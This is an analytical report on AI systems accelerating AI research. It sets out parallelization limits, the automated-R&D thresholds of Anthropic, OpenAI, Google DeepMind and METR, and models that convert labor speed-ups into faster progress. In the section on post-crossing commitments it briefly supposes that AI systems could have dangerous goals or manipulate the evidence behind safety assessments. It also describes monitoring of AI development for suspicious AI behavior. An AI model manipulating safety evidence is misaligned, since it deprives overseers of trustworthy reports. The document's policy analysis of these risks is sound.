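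The penalty could also be worse than any fixed exponent implies. With an exponent of 0.4, a company can still match any speed-up if it hires enough people. Trammell, in his July 2026 report for Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. He imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. There is a limit to how much research effort can be put to use at once.

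This limit is set by what Trammell calls "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example. Effective research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, parallelization technology or the amount of labor and compute. If current methods could use at most ten times a company's present staff, and the exponent up to that point was 0.4, extra people could never be worth more than a 2.5-fold serial speed-up. No number of extra people could then match a serial labor acceleration of 2.8.

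Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. New copies of a model can start out with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so the limit might jump when AI takes over the research, but it would still be finite. Experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more experiments at once without making each one shorter. Copies of one model also tend to share biases, and he suggests that Einstein and Bohr together could have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein.

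Whether this would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the limit rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit makes no difference. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these is right. He also notes that AI could speed up research in ways other than adding researchers, for instance by becoming more intelligent.

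*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and argues that having new ideas is fundamentally serial, so adding more agents doesn't help. On that view, AI could still compress a year of insights into a few days, but only by thinking a hundred times faster. This seems too strong, since separate teams sometimes have different ideas. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work in parallel, sharing their findings, on an open AI safety problem about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In 800 cumulative hours they closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the comparison doesn't show how far a single agent would have got in 800 hours.

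Trammell proposes measuring this directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how far they get in a fixed time. At some size, the extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Improvements also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the experiment would have to separate that effect from the losses caused by working in parallel.

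## What thresholds have AI developers set?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written thresholds for AI research into their safety policies, but none has formally defined them in terms of serial labor acceleration. Some of the thresholds concern AI replacing research staff, some concern how much AI helps staff, and others concern how fast AI improves. The closest thing to a threshold in serial labor acceleration comes from METR, which evaluates models but doesn't build them.

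A company can be past a threshold based on one measure and far short of a threshold based on another. For example, if AI makes a company's researchers three times as productive, the company may still need all of them, and its models may improve only a little faster than before.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic worried that if AI could speed up AI development, advances might come too quickly for the company to evaluate the risks.

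In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split this threshold in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do everything that an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic would do. This is a threshold for replacing staff, and Anthropic found it hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The higher level, AI R&D-5, was "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling counts better methods as if they were extra compute, so AI R&D-5 was a threshold for the pace of progress.

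Anthropic also had a shortcut for showing that a model was below both levels. If the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, the company didn't need to test it further. Anthropic promised to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act by showing that a model had crossed a threshold, but its own uncertainty weakened its case.

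The rewritten policy, version 3.0, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", as Anthropic later quoted it. This wording gave a number and a fixed period for comparison, but it could refer to either researcher productivity or AI capabilities. If Anthropic had chosen researcher productivity, its threshold would have been much closer to serial labor acceleration.

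Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective on April 2, defines the doubling as a doubling of progress in "aggregate capabilities". It also drops the comparison with 2018 to 2024. Anthropic would now compare the pace with the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research. On its website, the company described the update as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but it referred to "some substantive changes" in its changelog. The new baseline appears to be one of them, because a company can only estimate how fast AI would be improving today without AI's help, whereas it can measure how fast AI improved between 2018 and 2024.

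By this point, Anthropic had also dropped the entry-level researcher threshold. It left open bringing back something similar, saying it might make sense to add thresholds that models would reach earlier, or that would be easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

### The two-part test

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest version in early November. Under this version, Anthropic considers the automated R&D threshold met if either of two conditions holds.

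One condition is that Anthropic's models be capable of replacing its "entire set" of research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of competitive. Anthropic wouldn't actually have to replace anyone for the condition to be met. This is far more demanding than the old entry-level threshold. A model that could do everything except the work of a few senior scientists who set the research direction would fall short, however much it sped up everyone else.

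The other condition is "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has to observe or expect that AI capabilities overall are improving at twice the baseline rate. There are two baselines, and the pace has to be double both of them:

- the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research
- the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions, over a stretch of at least three model generations

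It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from AI automating research or engineering. Finally, a continuation of the trend has to seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. (In April it was enough that this "could" happen.)

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows threefold and better methods make that compute three times as effective, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". A company progressing at double the rate would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold (9 × 9) scaleup.

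Anthropic's threshold is harder to meet than it sounds if AI improves only the methods and the supply of chips grows as before. With compute still growing threefold, the methods would have to become 27 times as effective in a year, which normally takes three years of algorithmic progress. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. A figure for serial labor acceleration therefore can't be compared directly with this threshold, and how to convert it is disputed.

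Anthropic doesn't name a benchmark for "aggregate capabilities". It says AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. That may well be true, but the lack of a named benchmark leaves a lot of room for judgment in a test that depends on a factor of two.

### Observing and expecting

The words "observe or expect" mattered when Anthropic announced, in a stock market filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are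 consistent because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

A good reason to let a company act on what it expects is that benchmark scores are lagging indicators, as Zinner points out. By the time the scores of finished models show a faster trend, the research behind those models is over, and the company may be well into the next round. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

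Forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check than test results. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR had deep access to the company's data, but it lists forecasts for future models among the things that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing. More may come out in a report on where the company stands against its policy, which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

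METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed what METR describes as an "early warning threshold", while agreeing that catastrophic risks from them were low.

### Why only AI's contribution counts

AI-attributable acceleration is the part of any speed-up in AI progress that AI causes by doing research work. Anthropic's condition excludes speed-ups that come mainly from other sources, such as more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.

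Anthropic describes its threshold as an attempt to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and concedes that this has been hard to put into a workable test. If AI doubled the pace of a company's research, this feedback loop could speed up the research further without anybody deciding to spend more. A company that doubled its pace by hiring thousands of researchers and buying many more chips would need still more of both to double it again, and would eventually run out of one or the other.

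The automated R&D threshold in Anthropic's policy is meant to warn that the pace of progress may be about to accelerate out of control, and more chips alone don't give much reason to expect that. A doubling of the pace still halves the time safety researchers and regulators have between one level of capability and the next, whether it came from AI or a new data center. The policy's other thresholds cover some of that concern. For instance, a model that could help someone make biological weapons reaches the relevant threshold regardless of what made it arrive early.

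AI's share of a company's acceleration is difficult to estimate because the company cannot repeat the same year without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from the use of AI, but stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

Even when AI's share of an increase in the rate of progress is known, it can be unclear which comparison matters. If a company now progresses at 2 times its old rate and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the company would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Its progress has doubled compared with the old rate, but AI has made it only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 / 1.2).

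This is why it matters that Anthropic now has two baselines. The table shows three imaginary companies, each with a best past rate of 1.

| What happened | Rate expected today without AI | Actual rate | Met under version 3.1? | Met under version 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubled the pace | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| More staff and chips nearly doubled it | 1.8 | 2 | No | No |
| AI made up for a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | Arguably | No |

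(A "yes" here also assumes that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.)

Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold in July to address the possibility that other causes slow AI progress. Research might get harder as the easy improvements run out, or the supply of chips might grow more slowly. Progress could then be steady or even slowing, though it would be much slower still without AI. Anthropic decided that this should not count as crossing the threshold. If the slowdown from other causes kept cancelling out AI's growing contribution, there would be a strong argument that the trend would continue rather than accelerate.

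That follows from what the threshold is meant to detect, but it has a drawback. The third company depends on AI for half of its progress. If whatever was holding it back went away, its pace could jump within months, and the threshold would have given no warning. Serial labor acceleration would reflect AI's contribution in this company, since it doesn't depend on whether overall progress is speeding up.

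People also interpret the current test differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) restates it as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Four days before Anthropic announced its own determination, she concluded that the threshold already looked crossed. Her version compares current progress with the past but omits the comparison with a present-day company that has no AI. The imaginary company above with a factor of 1.7 would pass her version and fail the full test, so someone who gives both comparisons equal weight would need more evidence to agree with her.

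### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR

Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and other companies revise theirs too. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds described here use the 2025 wording, which either company may have changed since.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Because this level is defined by how much a model helps staff, it is closer to serial labor acceleration than anything in Anthropic's policy. But OpenAI compares the model to extra people rather than faster people, so the threshold is more like parallel labor acceleration.

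As a rough guide, giving each researcher one equally skilled assistant would double the research staff. Economists and forecasters use exponents of 0.4 to 0.7 to account for diminishing returns from adding people, so doubling the staff would produce a serial labor acceleration of only about 1.3 to 1.6. The real figure could be lower, since a research engineer can't do everything a researcher does. It could also be higher, because an assistant who works for one person needs less coordination than a new colleague with a separate project. OpenAI's baseline also makes a small difference, since its researchers already had some AI tools in 2024.

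OpenAI's "Critical" level is full automation of AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it. One is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The other is a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Like Anthropic, OpenAI combines replacement of staff with the pace of progress, but it sets the pace at five times the old rate instead of twice. In Anthropic's example of a ninefold scaleup per year, a year at five times the pace would mean a scaleup of about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold at twice the pace. OpenAI's level would come much later than Anthropic's on the same path, and it could not serve as an early warning in the same way.

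Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also separates faster progress from the replacement of staff. A model reaches its "acceleration" level for machine-learning research if using the model in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. A model reaches the "automation" level if it can do all the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" is a slightly different standard from Anthropic's "entire set" of scientists and engineers, since it doesn't refer to the work of running all the teams together. Anthropic also allows a larger difference in cost, and would accept AI that costs several times as much as staff.

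METR set its own threshold in August 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. One level it considered was AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, compared with researchers without AI assistance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the evaluation as a big step forward in judging how close new models are to posing a risk of catastrophic loss of control.

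METR's threshold is the only one here with the right unit and the right baseline. It still isn't quite serial labor acceleration, because it covers only researchers rather than a company's whole staff, and it doesn't specify whether "ten times" refers to the work researchers now do or to the value of what they achieve. At that level, the two readings give very different results. The researcher in the earlier example, with coding twenty times as fast, would be past the threshold on current-work acceleration (10.5) but less than halfway to it on serial labor acceleration (4.5).

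When METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it judged the company against Anthropic's own threshold, which is about the pace of progress, rather than this one. That makes sense for a review of another organization's report, but it means the most prominent outside assessment of AI research so far was also not in units of labor.

| Source of the threshold | Level | Unit | What follows |
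|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.1 (March 2025) | Automates an entry-level remote researcher | Replacement of staff | Stronger security, and a written case that the model's misalignment risks are acceptable |
| Anthropic, version 2.1 (March 2025) | Dramatically accelerates effective scaling | Pace of progress | Security against theft by states, at a minimum, and probably a similar written case |
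| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Could replace all research scientists and engineers | Replacement of staff | External review of heavily redacted risk reports, and delay in some circumstances |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Doubles the pace, plausibly because of AI | Pace of progress | The same |
| OpenAI (April 2025), High | Like an engineer assistant for every researcher | Help to staff, close to parallel labor acceleration | Security at OpenAI's High standard |
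| OpenAI (April 2025), Critical | Superhuman research agent, or a generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Replacement of staff, or pace of progress | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025), acceleration | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Pace of progress | Stronger security and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025), automation | Could replace any team working on AI | Replacement of staff | Still stronger security and a safety review |
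| METR (August 2025) | Speeds up researchers more than tenfold | Speed-up of staff | Nothing binding, since METR is an evaluator |

### What happens after a crossing

Anthropic promised more in early versions of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it reached the next level without adequate safeguards. For AI R&D-5, those safeguards would have included protecting its models from theft by states.

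Anthropic gave up this approach in February 2026. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also doubted that it could provide the strongest safeguards alone. The top security level for AI models on a scale from the research organization RAND is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and RAND considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic therefore now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone.

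For automated R&D, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing their models won't make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even someone backed by a major state. The argument should also cover malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Developers should also show that their AI systems don't have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By then AI might be doing much of the research behind the safety assessment, so Anthropic wants developers to consider that AI may have manipulated the evidence.

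Anthropic's own plan is more modest:

- ambitious research projects on security
- records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for security threats and for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems
- systematic tests of Claude's behavior and tendencies
- an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- risk reports on all of this, with external review

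However, according to a footnote in the policy, this list only summarizes commitments made elsewhere. Some of the work was finished before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The company had launched the security projects by April 2026, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached its goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards on October 6. It is good that the company started before crossing the threshold, but this also means that crossing it changes less than the list suggests.

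Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it has crossed the threshold for automated R&D. When a risk report covers such a model and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need, Anthropic must have at least one external reviewer examine the report. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and sees the full report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

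Some of Anthropic's commitments about competitors also depend on this term. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some companies are careless, the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It remains free to pause at any time and says it would strongly consider doing so in other cases.

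Anthropic based its November 10 determination on future models, so there may not yet be a highly capable model for a risk report to cover, in which case Anthropic has no duty to have the report reviewed. (METR had reviewed the relevant part of the August report anyway.) The commitments about competitors apply a little earlier, because they also cover models that Anthropic will "imminently" develop.

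OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter on paper, because at the Critical level OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. But OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is a different response to the same competitive problem. Google DeepMind recommends security at about the third of five levels on RAND's scale for acceleration and the fourth for automation. For a model at either of these capability levels, it also reviews the safety case before release and before large-scale use inside the company. The review before internal use is important for automated research because a model can speed up AI development without being released.

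Anthropic's most concrete steps since its determination are two delays, neither of which is in its list of planned measures for automated R&D. On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This directly delays the feedback loop in which each model helps build its successor. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended, though he said Anthropic might lengthen it. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

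## How much labor acceleration would double the pace of AI progress?

To compare its serial labor acceleration with Anthropic's threshold, a company has to work out how much that acceleration speeds up AI progress. Greenblatt published a two-step method for this in April 2026, in an appendix to his post for Redwood Research. Each step depends on a constant that nobody has measured well.

### From faster staff to faster progress

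Greenblatt assumes that research goes X times as fast if the staff work X times as fast and experiment compute also grows X-fold. (He ignores the fact that having more chips is slightly worse than having faster ones.) If only the staff speed up, research gains less, and he guesses how much less with a Cobb-Douglas formula:

algorithmic progress = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

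The exponents add up to 1, so multiplying both inputs by X multiplies progress by X. The 0.55 is the elasticity of progress to labor, so staff who work 1% faster improve the company's methods about 0.55% faster. The comparison is between a company with AI and the same company without it. Both have the same chips, so the ratio of their experiment compute is 1 and drops out. The supply of chips grows every year, but that speeds up both companies. With a serial labor acceleration of 4, algorithmic progress is about 2.14 times as fast (4^0.55).

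Better methods are only one reason why models improve. Companies also use more compute for training each year, and this continues at its old pace however productive the staff become. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to methods and one third to larger training runs:

overall progress = 2/3 × algorithmic progress + 1/3

For a labor acceleration of 4, that is 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.76. The table gives the results of the same two steps for other values.

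| Serial labor acceleration | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The first row is Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess that, in April, AI made Anthropic's staff 55% more productive but sped up model improvement by only 18%.

To double the overall pace of progress, a company has to improve its methods 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. This requires a labor acceleration of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. More generally, if methods account for a share *s* of progress and the exponent on labor is *a*, the labor acceleration needed for a doubling is (1 + 1/*s*)^(1/*a*).

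### Why published answers run from 3.5 to 40

Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponents but expects a doubling at a researcher uplift of about 3.5, because he asks when research progress alone doubles. This leaves out larger training runs, which is the same as setting *s* to 1. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities, which larger training runs also improve, so 5.3 is the better figure to compare with it.

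Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold labor acceleration would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.75, after rounding. Kwa calculates that an uplift of 2.83 would speed up research 1.77 times, but this figure isn't directly comparable because it doesn't measure overall progress. Converting it with Greenblatt's second step gives an overall speedup of only about 1.5.

Greenblatt also believes that under the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubling the pace of AI progress would take a serial labor acceleration of around 8x. He describes his own model as basically a simplified version of theirs with somewhat different constants. If methods account for two thirds of progress, 8x corresponds to an exponent of about 0.44 instead of 0.55.

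Anthropic gives the highest estimate. In the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it estimated that the roughly fourfold productivity gain its staff reported made overall progress less than twice as fast. It wrote that doubling the pace would take a gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40-fold. It didn't publish the elasticity behind this estimate, but the implied exponent is about 0.25 if methods account for two thirds of progress, or 0.19 if the exponent applies directly to overall progress. Either way, a fourfold acceleration would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

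Greenblatt was very skeptical that a labor acceleration of 40 would only double the pace of AI progress, and thought it would do much more. With his constants, it would make progress 5.4 times as fast. But he is unsure of those constants, and considers exponents on labor from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The next table shows the labor acceleration needed for a doubling, calculated from the general formula.

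| Exponent on labor | Research progress alone | Methods are 2/3 of overall progress | Methods are 1/2 of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

With Greenblatt's share of two thirds, the required labor acceleration ranges from 3.7 to 21. It also depends on the share of progress that doesn't come from compute, and one half is at least as defensible as two thirds. The speaker in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* guesses that everything other than compute has driven about half of recent progress. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, compute and methods each contribute a factor of three, which also makes the share one half. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates that methods improve threefold to tenfold a year and that training compute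 grows fourfold to fivefold. On those figures, methods account for roughly 40% to 60% of progress.

So it doesn't take an exotic model to arrive at 40. Greenblatt's lowest exponent and the share in Anthropic's illustration give 39, though nothing shows that Anthropic got its answer this way. (The formula is also less reliable at such high values, since Greenblatt trusts its shape only for increases below about thirtyfold.)

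The disagreement may also be partly about units. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic may have meant 40 on the scale of its survey, which might not measure serial labor acceleration. If staff answered with last week's actual work in mind, the survey measured current-work acceleration instead. For a researcher who spends half the week coding, as in the earlier example, a current-work acceleration of 40 requires coding to be 79 times as fast, which gives a serial labor acceleration of √79, or about 8.9. That is close to the AI Futures Project's 8. By the same calculation, the fourfold gain that staff reported would be a serial labor acceleration of about 2.6.

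### What companies' budgets imply

Cunningham and colleagues describe a way to estimate the exponent from a company's accounts. If a dollar spent on researchers produced more progress than a dollar spent on chips, a sensible company would hire more researchers and buy fewer chips. It would stop when the last dollar spent on each produced the same amount of progress. At that point, each input's elasticity equals its share of the research budget.

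A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training models. With that share as the exponent on labor, doubling the pace of AI progress would take a labor acceleration of about 16x if methods account for two thirds of progress, or 27x if they account for half. Greenblatt's estimate of 5.3x would then look much too low.

However, a company can only buy more people, not faster ones, so the share of its budget spent on staff understates the value of speed. If the exponent on headcount is 0.7, a staff share of one third implies an exponent on speed of 0.42, and the pace of AI progress doubles at a labor acceleration of about 9x. If the exponent on headcount is 0.4, the exponent on speed is 0.56, almost exactly Greenblatt's 0.55, and the pace doubles at about 5x. (If the exponent on headcount is *p* and the exponent on speed is *a*, the best share of the budget for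 staff is *pa* / (*pa* + 1 − *a*).)

Budget shares have other weaknesses as evidence. They reflect a company's beliefs about the value of researchers and chips, and those beliefs may be wrong. They also describe the effect of a small change in labor, whereas the question here is about staff who are several times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also found no data on how much companies spend running AI for research.

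AI researchers tend to emphasize compute as a constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which researchers estimated how much sooner three, ten or thirty years' worth of progress would arrive if cognitive labor became abundant. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said their field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so abundant labor wouldn't speed up progress enormously. This is a reason to prefer a lower exponent, although a backlog also makes it more valuable to choose the right experiments, which better or faster researchers could do.

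### Can labor make up for a shortage of compute?

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that enough labor can always compensate for fixed compute. Under it, staff working a million times as fast would make research go 2,000 times as fast with the same compute. The more general CES formula drops this assumption by adding a parameter, ρ, that describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is 0, CES is the same as Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, labor and compute are complements, and with fixed compute, research speed approaches a limit as labor increases.

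*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates these ceilings assuming that labor and compute start out equally important. The last column of the table adds the labor acceleration that would double overall progress if methods account for two thirds of that progress.

| ρ | Highest possible speed of algorithmic progress | Labor acceleration needed for a doubling |
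|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | No limit | 6.3 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 7.7 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 11 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 14 |
| −1 | 2 | No amount is enough |

Moderate complementarity makes less difference to a doubling than to an intelligence explosion. At ρ = −0.4, the value Epoch AI has used, research can never go more than about six times as fast, but a labor acceleration of 11 is still enough for a doubling. Below about −0.76, labor alone can't double the pace, because methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast and the maximum research speedup is lower than that. Economists' estimates of ρ reportedly range from −1.2 to −0.15, which includes values on both sides of that threshold.

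*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure how easily compute can replace labor at AI companies. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so compute per employee should have risen far more if compute easily replaces labor than if it doesn't. Whitfill and Wu looked for this pattern at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, which is above 1 if the two are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements.

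Two versions of the model produced opposite results. In the first, which measured research compute directly, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute was 2.58, making them good substitutes. In the second, which measured how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labor is useless without extra experiments. With equal weights on labor and compute, an elasticity of 2.58 implies that a labor acceleration of about 4.5 would double the pace of progress, while an elasticity of zero implies that no amount of labor acceleration would.

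The data are too weak to choose between them. They cover 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to rely on sources such as job postings for most of the wages. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, but both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still called the findings inconclusive.

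The labor acceleration needed to double the pace of AI progress depends most on whether researchers have to test their ideas at nearly full scale. If they do, each test takes more compute as the largest models grow. More efficient methods don't help, because they increase the effective size of the tests and of the full-scale model by the same factor.

If small experiments are enough, compute is much less of a limit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. With abundant labor, a company could also get more out of its compute, for instance by catching bugs before an experiment starts and stopping the experiment once the result is clear. Some kinds of research, such as work on prompts and on the software around a model, need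 little compute.

Small tests probably can't replace all the large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which methods for the initial stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest. Researchers who worked only with small models would have missed much of that gain. But labor and compute both stayed valuable while research compute grew more than ten-million-fold, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero. The true value is probably somewhere in between, which makes a doubling harder to reach than Greenblatt's formula suggests but not impossible.

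### Doubling the pace and keeping it doubled

Greenblatt's conversion gives the speed of progress at one moment, and he explicitly leaves out diminishing returns to research. Anthropic instead looks for a *sustained* doubling, and reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it didn't see one.

The difference matters because improvements usually get harder to find. Economists measure this with the return to research, the number of times software doubles in efficiency or usefulness when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two copies of the AI on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, so progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress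 speeds up. Progress holds a steady pace when the return is 1, meaning each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1, because AI methods and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. Forethought's best guess was between 1 and 4, or about 0.5 to 2 if the supply of chips stops growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a reason to prefer the lower figures. The estimates come from years when compute was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have been possible only because of more chips.

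With a return of 1, a lasting jump in labor acceleration to 5.3 gives a company a fixed lead over its old path. Suppose the company's research effort normally triples every year. The jump multiplies that effort by 2.5, an increase the company would have reached within ten months anyway. The company therefore stays ten months ahead of where it would have been.

The doubled pace fades quickly in this calculation. Methods improve 2.5 times as fast as normal at first, about 1.5 times as fast after six months and 1.25 times as fast after a year. After *t* years, the figure is 1 / (1 − 0.6 × 3^−*t*). Overall progress falls from 2 times the normal pace to about 1.35 times after six months and 1.17 times after a year. With a return of 2 and the same normal pace of progress, the slowdown takes twice as long.

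To keep the pace doubled, the company's labor acceleration would have to keep rising. After the initial jump, it would have to grow about twentyfold every year if the return is 1, or about 4.5-fold every year if the return is 2. These figures come from a very simple model, but they show why a company could reach 5.3 and still not see a sustained doubling, especially if it got there gradually.

Labor acceleration rises as models improve, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. AI can become more efficient, so that the same chips do more research work, or more capable, so that fewer tasks still require people. Amdahl's law limits the gains from efficiency alone as long as people still have to do some of the tasks.

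Cunningham and colleagues estimate how large this effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point requires methods that are about 15% more efficient. If the return to research is 1, a model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%, or the next point will take longer than the last.

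They compare this with Anthropic's fourfold survey result, which they think is very likely too high. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The 9% figure also overstates the growth in research effort, which includes compute as well as labor. Under Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold labor acceleration raises research effort only 2.14 times, or about 5% per point.

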